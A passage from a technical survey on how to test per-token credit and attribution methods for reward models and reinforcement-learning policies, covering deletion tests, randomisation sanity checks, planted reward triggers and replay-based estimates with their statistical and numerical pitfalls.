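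*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the scores of mathematics reward models changed when parts of the text were removed. The researchers removed either the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the score least, and leaving only the answer changed it most. They then had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% when the reward model saw the full text, 66.1% without the question and 65.5% without the first half of the solution. A single solution averaged 64.4%, so selecting without the question kept 1.7 of the 2.1 percentage points gained with the full text.

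When Xu and colleagues deleted the question, the reward model's score changed little. It changed more when they kept the question but randomly altered its numbers, so the score evidently depends on the question even though deleting it has little effect. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem. Redundancy may partly explain the small effect of deletion, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers from the question, and the reward model can then do without the original.

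*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids broken text by rewriting responses instead of deleting tokens. A language model names behaviours that might explain why a reward model ranked one response above another, such as giving a concrete example. If an explanation is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-ranked response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-ranked one should lower its score. Explanations from GPT-4o passed both tests 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. About 25% would have passed if each edit had moved the score up or down at random.

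He and colleagues then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that passed. For the best model, only 48% of behaviours passed both parts of the test, even though its explanations predicted the reward model's preferences with 92% accuracy. Per-token credit could likewise predict rewards well while being wrong about individual tokens.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that small paraphrases can reverse a reward model's preference. So when a rewrite adds a concrete example and the score goes up, the cause may be the example or the new wording around it. One control is to rewrite every response twice, once to change the behaviour and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Incidental changes in style then affect both.

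### Choosing the test to fit the claim

With several tests available, people might hope that a good explanation would pass them all. But these are the three criteria that Shanklin and colleagues proved can contradict one another. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20, which falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 when one feature is missing. They compare three explanations, and use the two highest-ranked features of each for comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

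| Scores for the four features | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1st and 2nd | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2nd and 3rd | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3rd and 4th | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test, even though the model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The first explanation gives the exact effect of deleting any one feature, but its top two features alone score only 1 out of 20, because the first is useful only when the others are present. The same could happen if the features were four phrases in a response and the model were a reward model.

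Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation has to contain a definite claim before anyone can call it accurate, and that a list of scores doesn't establish what that claim is. They therefore don't think any single test is the true measure of faithfulness. The choice of test has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation and any rules that govern it.

One example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would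 lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The Shapley ranking makes sense if the purpose is to divide responsibility for the refusal, but it is hard to defend if the purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records.

The right test for a credit map also depends on the claim being made. Comprehensiveness tests whether the reward depended on a set of tokens, and sufficiency tests whether those tokens were enough to earn it. Infidelity can use single deletions to test a claim about size, such as "Without this token, the reward would have been 0.4 lower." An engineer who wants to know whether a reward model rewards flattery should delete all the flattering phrases together, since deleting them one at a time may not change the reward.

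The choice of comparison point also needs justification. For loans, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. The corresponding comparison for a rewarded response would be with another response that the policy could have written to the same prompt, and the policy would rarely write one full of blanks.

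## Randomised models, permuted rewards and planted causes

Deletion tests change the response and keep the reward model the same. We can instead keep the response the same and change the model or the rewards. Credit that stays the same can't have depended on whatever changed. A developer can also design a reward with a known cause, then check whether the credit is assigned to that cause.

### Randomising the model or its training labels

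Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests for image classifiers. The parameter test compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same network after its weights are randomised. They usually randomised the layers in a cascade, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input.

The label test trains a second network on the same images with randomly permuted labels. Large networks can memorise such labels, and the second network reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If an explanation stayed the same after a network was trained on CT scans with random diagnoses, it evidently had nothing to do with how scans relate to diagnoses.

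Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which finds the image regions that matter to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, which anyone judging by eye would have missed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

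Newer methods can also fail the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the SplitLRP method ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a correlation of about 1.00. The paper attributes this to very large numbers in the backward pass, which swamp any change in those layers.

### Why a failed test can mislead

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of these failures came from the choice of task. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image. A random network may therefore respond mostly to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' saliency maps then match even if the saliency method is sound.

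They designed tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the photograph that mattered. The evidence was mostly example maps compared by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Still, the examples show that the method's maps can depend on the model.

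Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the similarity measure. Many of these tests use SSIM, an index of how alike two images look that depends on the covariance between them. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is low and the method that produced them scores very well. Gradient methods benefit from this because their maps are noisy. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the parameter test, but it did much better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the classifier.

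Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When they randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed was correct.

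Even without skip connections, strong signals tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into one neuron, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the second group makes the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

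*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied policies that plan delivery routes. It changed the stop with the highest attribution and counted how often the policy's decision flipped, instead of comparing saliency maps. Decisions flipped more often in trained policies than in policies with random weights. For one architecture, the trained rate was only about 1.7 times the random rate, compared with 3.5 times or more for others, and the paper concludes that part of that architecture's saliency was there before any learning.

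A failure therefore disqualifies a map only if the model's output changed and a correct map would have changed too. Passing is even less conclusive, because a method that drew fresh random noise for every model would pass both tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Changing the reward and keeping the response

Similar tests of per-token credit could randomise the part of the reward model that produces the score, permute the rewards among rollouts of one prompt, or keep the reward and change the policy. No published study seems to have run these tests, but for several methods the formulas already determine the result.

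A reward model usually ends in a reward head, a list of weights $w$ that turns the network's final internal state $h$ into a score. *reward-lens* writes this as $r = w^\top h + b$. Replacing $w$ with random numbers would remove the model's preferences without changing how it processes the text.

Randomising the reward model's head would not change ABC's attention weights, because they come from the layers below it. It would multiply every token's credit by the same factor, so a colour map scaled to its largest value would look either the same or exactly inverted. An ABC map therefore can't show which words raise the head's score.

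RED's credit for a token, $w^\top(h_t - h_{t-1})$, depends on the head $w$. So do SCAR's exact Shapley values, which equal $w$ applied to each token's average effect on $h$. Suppose $h$ consists of two numbers, "not" moves it by (−3, 4), and a full stop moves it by (0.1, −0.1). With $w = (1, 0)$ the credits are −3 and 0.1, and with $w = (0, 1)$ they are 4 and −0.1. Both signs flip, but "not" still has far more credit in absolute terms. A faithful method can therefore produce similar maps of absolute credit for two different heads, so the comparison has to keep the signs. P2T's final rewards, which have lost the signs, might fail this comparison as a result.

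Random noise would also pass this test. We could catch it by replacing the head's weights $w$ with $-w$, which should exactly reverse every token's effect on the score. Noise wouldn't reverse in this way. A developer could also run an equivalent of the label test by randomly choosing which response in each training pair counts as preferred and training a new reward model on those labels. This takes a full training run but avoids the artificial combination of trained layers and a random head.

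We can permute a verifier's rewards among the rollouts of one prompt and compute the credit again, since a verifier has no head to randomise. This changes only which reward each text gets, while the prompt, the texts and the number of successes stay the same.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, describe credit that should be very sensitive to this. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the policy's internal state at each token into a long list of features, most of them zero. SAEPO compares each token's features with those in the other rollouts for the same prompt. The token's score is

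$$S = \rho\,(s^+ - s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is its average similarity to the correct rollouts and $s^-$ its average similarity to the wrong ones. The factor $\rho$ is 1 if half the rollouts are correct and smaller otherwise. SAEPO normalises the score and adds it to the usual advantage.

In the example of four answers to 12 × 15, "split" in rollout 1 might have a similarity of 0.9 to rollout 2, which uses the same words, 0.3 to rollout 3 and 0.4 to rollout 4. Of these three, only rollout 4 is correct, so we subtract the average similarity to the other two from 0.4, and the score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. There are six ways to give two of the four rollouts a reward of 1, and they produce scores of ±0.2, ±0.35 and ±0.55. The real score is among the smallest in magnitude, so it is no evidence that "split" had anything to do with the reward, or that splitting the number was a mistake.

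Permuting the rewards across rollouts gives a statistical test for each token. Four rollouts are too few for this test. If two are correct, there are only six ways to arrange the rewards, so even the highest score would come up by chance one time in six. With 16 rollouts, half of them correct, there are 12,870 arrangements. A 500-token response would still have about 25 tokens that passed a 5% threshold by chance, so the threshold would need to be stricter.

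### Credit that doesn't depend on what was rewarded

Credit based only on uncertainty can't respond to permuted rewards in this way. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) gives formulas for weights based on surprisal (how improbable a token was), the fall in entropy after the token, and how far its log-probability has moved from a reference model's. None of these formulas contains the reward, and the advantage only multiplies the finished weights. In the group of four, every advantage is +1 or −1, so permuting the rewards can reverse the sign of a token's credit but can't change its size. The same tokens would therefore have stood out even if the verifier had rewarded wrong answers.

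CreditFilter, the margin method of Liu and colleagues, and *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) use different weights for good and bad rollouts. TIDE uses a distance $d$ between the next-token probabilities of the policy and a reference model, ranging from 0 (identical) to 1. In a successful rollout, a token's score is $d$ multiplied by its entropy. In a failed one, TIDE uses $1 - d$ instead, so the blame falls on tokens where the policy stayed close to the reference.

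Suppose two tokens both have a normalised entropy of 0.5, and their distances are 0.2 and 0.8. If the score uses the entropy unchanged, the tokens score 0.1 and 0.4 after a success and 0.4 and 0.1 after a failure. With TIDE's usual settings, the second token gets about 1.8 times the weight of the first after a success, and the ratio reverses after a failure. Permuting the rewards therefore only switches the map between two versions, both fixed before the verifier ran. The reward contributes one bit of information, which isn't enough to identify the part of the text the verifier checked. Zhang and colleagues interpret their scores as identifying pivotal reasoning steps. That could be true of the policy's reasoning even though the scores contain no information about the verifier's rule.

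Changing the policy should not affect credit that describes how the reward depends on a finished text. SCAR, for example, should give the same scores for the same response and reward model, whichever policy wrote the response. But VinePPO's credit should change with the policy that writes the continuations, and credit from uncertainty should change even more directly.

Lafuente-Mercado argues that surprisal often changes little with training. Many developers train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter shifts the model's internal states only slightly, so surprisal after training mostly repeats the pattern from before, which resembles failing the parameter test. The alternative, ARCA, weights each token by the length of the vector $h^{\text{adapted}} - h^{\text{base}}$, the difference in the model's last-layer state with the adapter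 on and off. This weight depends on what training changed, though like surprisal it doesn't use the current step's reward. ARCA would therefore respond to a new adapter but not to permuted rewards.

The formulas lead to these predictions:

| Credit | Should change the map | Shouldn't change the map |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | New weights in the layers below the reward head | A random reward head, except for a common factor |
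| SCAR, RED | A random reward head | A different policy |
| VinePPO | A different policy, or rewards permuted among the sampled continuations | Rewards permuted among the original rollouts, except at the last step |
| SAEPO | Permuted rewards, or a different policy | A swap between two rollouts with equal rewards |
| MRTPO | Different verifier information, or a different policy | Permuted values of one reward, except for a factor on that reward's share |
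| Surprisal, entropy, ARCA | A different policy | Permuted rewards, except for a factor for the whole rollout |
| CreditFilter, TIDE | A different policy | Permuted rewards, except for a switch between two versions |

VinePPO needs its own permutation because it scores fresh continuations. If we shuffled the continuations' rewards among all the points in a rollout, every point would have about the same estimated chance of success, and the credit should shrink to noise around zero. For MRTPO, we would swap the verifier's information, for instance by replacing the reference query with one from another prompt.

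### Rewards with a known trigger

A planted cause allows a stricter test, because the credit must not only change but also fall in the right place. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, developed a careful version for image classifiers. They randomly gave each image one of two new labels, so nothing in the original picture could predict it. They then altered only the images that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that predicts the new labels well must be using the alteration.

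The random labels matter because a network may ignore a planted cause if it has another way to succeed. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, but used only those at the edge. An attribution method that gave the central objects no credit would have been correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using one of five image alterations for each network, and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution there on average, but those regions already covered 40% of the image.

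One experiment on text used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. In another experiment, the articles depended on the label in only one half of each review. Models that first select some words and then classify from those alone chose almost only articles, but sometimes picked ones from the uninformative half.

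A similar test for credit would be easy to set up with a verifier. The developer picks a phrase that the policy already writes in perhaps a third of its rollouts, such as "let me check", and rewards every response that contains it, whether or not the answer is right. The developer also picks an equally common phrase as a decoy and doesn't reward it. If credit explains the reward, it should concentrate on the first phrase and not on the decoy. Because the developer wrote the reward rule, there is no need to check whether a network has learned it.

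When credit is based on the chance of success, the test has to run early in training, or on saved rollouts from that stage. Suppose the policy writes the phrase with probability $p$ at the only point where it could appear. Writing it raises the chance of reward from $p$ to 1, so the phrase gets a credit of $1 - p$. That is 0.7 when $p$ is 0.3 but only 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. Once the policy has thoroughly learned the trigger, the correct credit for it is close to zero.

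Failed rollouts need separate treatment because they contain no trigger to attribute the failure to. Zhou and colleagues faced the same problem with images, because a network can base its answer on the absence of a watermark. They counted attribution as correct if it fell anywhere an alteration could have appeared.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* comes closest to this test. It used 192 responses from each of two models to prompts with several constraints, such as ending with a given phrase. The checker for each constraint reads a known part of the response. When a response satisfied a constraint, that part held about 30% of MRTPO's relevance score for the constraint but made up about a tenth of the tokens. For required closing phrases, about 40% of the relevance fell on 4% of the tokens. When required quotation marks were missing, the relevance moved to the first token, where the opening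 mark should have been.

This is clearly better than chance, but most of the relevance was outside the text that the checker read. MRTPO also spreads half of each advantage evenly, so a closing phrase with 40% of the relevance would get only about 22% of the credit for its constraint. Some of the rest might be justified if earlier words made the phrase more likely, but the checker didn't read those words. The test was also fairly easy, because the policy had the constraint in its prompt. MRTPO can't score a hidden quirk in a reward model, because nobody has written a description of it.

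A developer could test whether per-token credit reveals hidden quirks by planting one in a reward model. Following Zhou and colleagues, they would choose at random which response in each training pair counts as preferred, add "Great question!" to it, and train the reward model on these pairs. If the model predicts the new labels well, it must rely on the phrase, so the phrase should receive the credit. No published study seems to have tested per-token credit on a deliberately flawed reward model in this way.

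### A planted fault in an agent's run

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) planted causes in sequences of agent actions instead of single tokens. The method, CAR, returns to one step of a failed run and has the same policy choose again from that step onward. It repeats this many times and measures how far the failure rate falls. Shah tested it on small artificial models in which the step that caused the failure was known in advance.

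One example has three steps, and only the second affects whether the run fails. Suppose the second step goes wrong half the time. In a failed run, resampling that step lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.5. Resampling the first step has the same effect, because the second step is then resampled too. CAR therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. Resampling the third step changes nothing, so CAR correctly attributes the failure to the second.

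In another model, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong. For this case CAR uses Shapley values, in which "adding" a step means keeping the action the agent originally took. The exact total in Shah's test is $1 - q^2 = 0.91$, so each step goes wrong with probability $q = 0.3$. The failure rate is 0.09 with both steps free, 0.3 with one held at its original mistake and 1 with both held. A step therefore contributes 0.21 if added first and 0.70 if added second, or 0.455 on average. CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third. Measuring the steps separately would have overstated their effects, giving 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one.

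These results show that the estimator works when the assumptions hold, which Shah rightly treats as a minimum requirement. They don't show how well CAR would find the cause of a real failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which reviews several such methods, notes that CAR's validation used synthetic models. Real runs have more steps. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't simply be repeated, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

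### From planted causes to natural ones

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that success with one planted cause doesn't reliably carry over even to another planted cause. SHAP worked much better for some alterations than for others. Making an alteration more visible consistently improved results only for SHAP on watermarks, which is unfortunate because people most need help with causes they can't easily see.

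They also weakened the planted cause by keeping the original label for a share $r$ of the images, which made the bird itself informative. For a nearly perfect network, the Shapley value of the altered region should be at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, or 70% when $r$ is 0.8. SHAP's attribution to the altered region declined as expected for watermarks but not for the other alterations. A natural reward is likely to resemble this mixed case, with correctness, length and tone all contributing.

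Chance differences between training runs can also be large enough to make a single successful run misleading. In one of the experiments with uninformative articles, the first network focused its attention on the informative ones, but over 11 runs the average was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

Natural reward models may also have more redundancy than a planted rule. The *reward-lens* paper tested two public reward models on about 695 preference pairs each. It compared each internal component's share of the score with the effect of swapping that component's activity between the preferred and rejected responses. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so the shares didn't predict the effects. The paper suggests that other pathways compensate. Redundant phrases in a response could cause the same problem for per-token credit, although these tests covered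 components rather than tokens.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any attribution method on a model with known causes before using it on the real one. For per-token credit, the dry run should use the same policy and trainer as the real run, and the planted causes should resemble the ones an overseer is worried about. Someone looking for flattery could reward any of twenty flattering phrases, mix this with a reward for correct answers, and repeat the training several times. If the credit doesn't pick out the flattery in these runs, then finding none in the real run doesn't show that the real reward didn't favour it.

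## Replaying a response from a chosen token

Natural rewards have no planted cause to check the credit against. A researcher can still test whether a token mattered by going back to it and sampling the rest of the response from the policy again. VinePPO computes its credit this way, and Causal Agent Replay uses the same idea to find faults in agents' runs. The main difficulty is noise, because researchers can rarely tell whether one particular token mattered from a practical number of continuations.

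### Comparing two tokens at one position

The test has four steps:

1. Cut a rollout just before a chosen token $a$.
2. Pick an alternative token $a'$ that the policy could have written there.
3. Let the policy write $K$ continuations after $a$ and another $K$ after $a'$.
4. Score all of them and subtract the second success rate from the first.

With $x_{<t}$ for the text before the cut, and $c_k$ and $c'_k$ for the continuations, the estimate is

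$$\hat A_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x_{<t}, a, c_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x_{<t}, a', c'_k).$$

In the 12 × 15 example, every continuation after "60" succeeded and every continuation after "50" failed, so the replay contrast between them is 1. VinePPO gave "60" a credit of only 0.44, because it compares "60" with whatever the policy would have written at that point, which is often "60" itself. If the policy writes $a$ with probability $p$ and $a'$ otherwise, and $v$ is the chance of success after each, then

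$$v(a) - \big[p\,v(a) + (1-p)\,v(a')\big] = (1-p)\,\big[v(a) - v(a')\big].$$

Here $p$ is 5/9, so the value change is $1-p = 4/9$ of the replay contrast of 1, or about 0.44. A token that the policy almost always writes can therefore have a large replay contrast and almost no value change. Any test of VinePPO-style credit against replay has to account for the factor $1-p$.

We also need to sample fresh continuations after the original token, not only after its replacement. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time whether it writes "so" or "thus", and we look at a failed rollout that contains "so". If we used that one failure as the success rate for "so", we would compare 0 with 0.5 and wrongly conclude that "so" made failure more likely.

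The contrast is a causal effect because only one token changes before the policy generates the rest of the response. But like VinePPO's credit, it holds only for the current policy, and it depends on the replacement token. For example, replacing "60" with "sixty" would probably give a contrast near zero.

Replay also keeps the policy frozen, so the contrast would be the same whether the trainer gave the token a credit of 4, gave it −4 or discarded the rollout. Replay can therefore test how well credit measures value change, but it can't show which tokens the update made more likely.

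### How many continuations it takes

Each continuation scores 1 or 0. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half. Averaging $K$ continuations divides the variance by $K$, and subtracting two independent averages adds their variances. The standard error of the contrast is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{K} + \frac{0.25}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{K}}.$$

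The third column below gives the chance that a token with no effect at all still gets a contrast of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other:

| Continuations per token ($K$) | Standard error | False contrast of 0.5 or more | Continuations needed for a 500-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 29% | 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 8% | 8,000 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.7% | 16,000 |
| 200 | 0.05 | practically 0 | 200,000 |

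Even the last row isn't very precise, since a true effect of 0.1 would be only two standard errors from zero. The noise is smaller when the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. At a success rate of 95%, 38 continuations per token are enough for a standard error of 0.05.

Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, estimated the chance of success after each token from eight continuations and turned the estimates into advantages for training. The advantages often had the wrong sign for tokens early in the response, where the chance of success is still close to the policy's average on the prompt and the differences to measure are therefore small. Training on these estimates did worse than plain GRPO.

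### Restarting the policy from text

The software is a second source of error in replay. While a model writes, the engine that runs it stores intermediate results for every token. Most replay studies don't keep these results and instead feed the text back in as a new prompt, assuming that this returns the model to the same state. The restored state is only approximately the same.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. An engine's order of additions depends on how many requests it is processing together and on whether it is reading a prompt or writing new tokens. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the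 most likely token, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured what such differences do to per-token credit. The experiment used school-level mathematics problems and positions where the policy's two most likely tokens had similar probabilities. Matteson replayed each position three times with the same random seeds. The first pass resumed from the stored results, the second repeated the first exactly, and the third fed the text back in. The main measure was how often the contrast changed between positive, zero and negative. The table gives five of the six configurations:

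| Model and $K$ | Changed after an exact repeat | Changed after feeding text back in | Overlap of selected tokens, exact repeat | Overlap of selected tokens, text fed back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 7B trained with GRPO, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |

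Across all six, feeding the text back in caused 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than an exact repeat did. These percentages exclude positions where every pass gave zero. If we count only positions where the first pass was nonzero, the gap is 7 to 21 points.

In the exact repeats, 9–23% of the contrasts changed even though the requests and seeds were identical. A tiny rounding difference can change one token in a continuation, and the rest may then differ.

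Most changes were to or from exactly zero, and few were complete reversals. Between 0.5% and 6.2% of contrasts switched between positive and negative when the text was fed in again, compared with 0–5.9% for exact repeats. Sixteen continuations did no better than four on this measure, probably because exact zeros become rarer as $K$ grows and many small contrasts end up slightly positive or slightly negative.

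The experiment was limited to one type of problem and one engine, and it did not include feeding the same text in twice to measure how much those passes differ. Matteson also develops software for saving a model's stored state, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses, although the first fix it recommends is someone else's.

That fix is a set of batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests the engine is handling. When Matteson switched them on, all three passes gave identical results at all 395 positions tested. The kernels slow the engine down. In an early test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with them and 26 without them. vLLM, the engine Matteson used, now needs only one setting to turn them on, though its documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta. LMSYS's *Towards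 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for another engine.

Batch-invariant kernels make an estimate repeatable but not accurate. With $K = 4$, the engine will return the same contrast every time it runs with the same seeds, but new seeds would give a different one, and the contrast's standard error can still be as high as 0.35.

### Why averages survive and selections don't

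Feeding the text back into the model shifted Matteson's contrasts by −0.011 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. Errors like these cancel when averaged over many tokens, so Matteson doesn't think they undermine published averages.

Several methods select individual "critical" tokens by taking those whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. Matteson imitated them with a threshold of 0.5 in either direction. Each overlap figure in the table is the number of tokens selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. With four continuations per token, contrasts come in steps of 0.25, so a different outcome in one continuation can move a token across the threshold. Whenever a token was selected only once, at least one of its two estimates was within 0.25 of the threshold.

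Sampling noise causes the same problem, and fixing the engine doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens raise the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, and the other 900 leave it at 0.5. With $K = 4$, the average contrast over all 1,000 is accurate to about 0.01. But a threshold of 0.5 would select roughly 68 of the 100 tokens that have an effect and 260 of the other 900, so about four in five tokens labelled "critical" would have no effect.

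Replay is therefore better suited to testing a credit method than to checking one coloured word. A researcher could replay 400 tokens with high positive credit and 400 chosen by a shuffled control, with four continuations per arm. The difference between the two averages would have a sampling error of about 0.025. This takes 6,400 continuations, enough to measure only 16 individual tokens with a standard error of 0.05. The tokens should come from many prompts, since effects within one prompt may be similar.

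Scores without a sign, such as entropy, are supposed to measure the size of a token's effect in either direction, so positive and negative contrasts shouldn't cancel. Squaring the contrasts prevents this, but noise then inflates the average. At $K = 4$ and a success rate of one half, tokens with no effect would have an average squared contrast of 0.125. If we instead replay each token twice with independent seeds and multiply the two contrasts, the errors cancel on average and the product estimates the true squared effect.

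### Do two replays agree?

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) compared two independent replays to measure how consistent replay is. (Haiyue Zhang is not the author of the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*.) The study concerns an agent's turns, each a whole action, so its results may not carry over to single tokens. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment.

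Zhang chose four turns from each of 43 runs, 172 in total. At each turn, the original action and four alternatives sampled from the policy got 16 continuations each, and Zhang then repeated everything with new seeds. That makes 27,520 continuations in two banks. The contrast at each turn was the success rate after the original action minus the average rate after the four alternatives. Zhang compared the full second bank with different amounts of data from the first:

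| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

Pearson's correlation uses the values of the contrasts, and Spearman's uses only their order. More continuations made the values agree much better but hardly improved agreement in the order. This is probably because a few turns with large effects stood out in both banks, which raises Pearson's correlation, while noise determined the order of the many turns with effects near zero. Only 3 of the 172 contrasts in the second bank were clearly different from zero. The 95% interval for the Spearman correlation is wide, from 0.13 to 0.52.

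Agreement was better within a single run, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.60 across the 29 runs where Zhang could compute one. Of the 150 pairs of turns from the same run that were not tied in either bank, 103 had the same order in both. So replay may be a reasonable guide to which turns within a run mattered more, even if it can't rank turns from different runs.

An older and larger set of replays in the same study shows how easily noise can look like a finding. It had only three continuations per action, and 540 of its 1,768 turns had a nonzero contrast. It would be natural to conclude that about 30% of turns mattered. But let $s$ be the number of successes after the original action and $M$ the number among all 15 continuations. The contrast is

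$$\frac{s}{3} - \frac{M-s}{12} = \frac{5s - M}{12},$$

which is zero only if $M = 5s$. A single success anywhere among the 15 therefore guarantees a nonzero contrast. In 509 of the 540 turns, the total number of successes ruled out a zero in this way. If chance alone had distributed the successes among the actions, about 537 turns would have had nonzero contrasts. The 540 are thus no evidence about how many turns mattered.

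### Hindsight credit follows likelihood

Zhang used the older replays to test two kinds of credit. The first, hindsight credit adapted from HCAPO, rescores each action with the outcome in the prompt. The second came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that rated every turn −1, 0 or 1.

Neither the judge's scores nor hindsight credit matched replay closely. The median Spearman correlation within runs was 0.114 for the judge and 0.019 for hindsight credit. In a permutation test, the judge's correlation was unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0024$), but hindsight credit showed no detectable alignment. Zhang also subtracted, for each run, the correlation of a shuffled copy of the same scores. The remaining difference was 0.026 for the judge and −0.103 for hindsight credit, and both intervals included zero.

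These correlations probably understate the true relationship, because three continuations per action give a noisy estimate to compare against. In Zhang's simulations, a correlation set at 0.30 was measured as only about 0.12. The newer replays didn't resolve this for the judge, since only 13 runs allowed a comparison, with at most four turns each. Their median correlation was 0.775 with both the old three continuations and 16, and the interval at 16 ran from 0 to 0.775. The judge's scores may well contain information about which turns mattered, but this study can't show how much.

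Hindsight credit closely followed the policy's own probability for the action. The median correlation within runs was 0.863 for the Qwen policy and 0.937 for a Llama policy. The replay contrasts were essentially unrelated to that probability, with correlations of −0.027 and −0.034. This suggests that hindsight credit was high mainly for actions the policy was already likely to write, and that those actions mattered no more than others.

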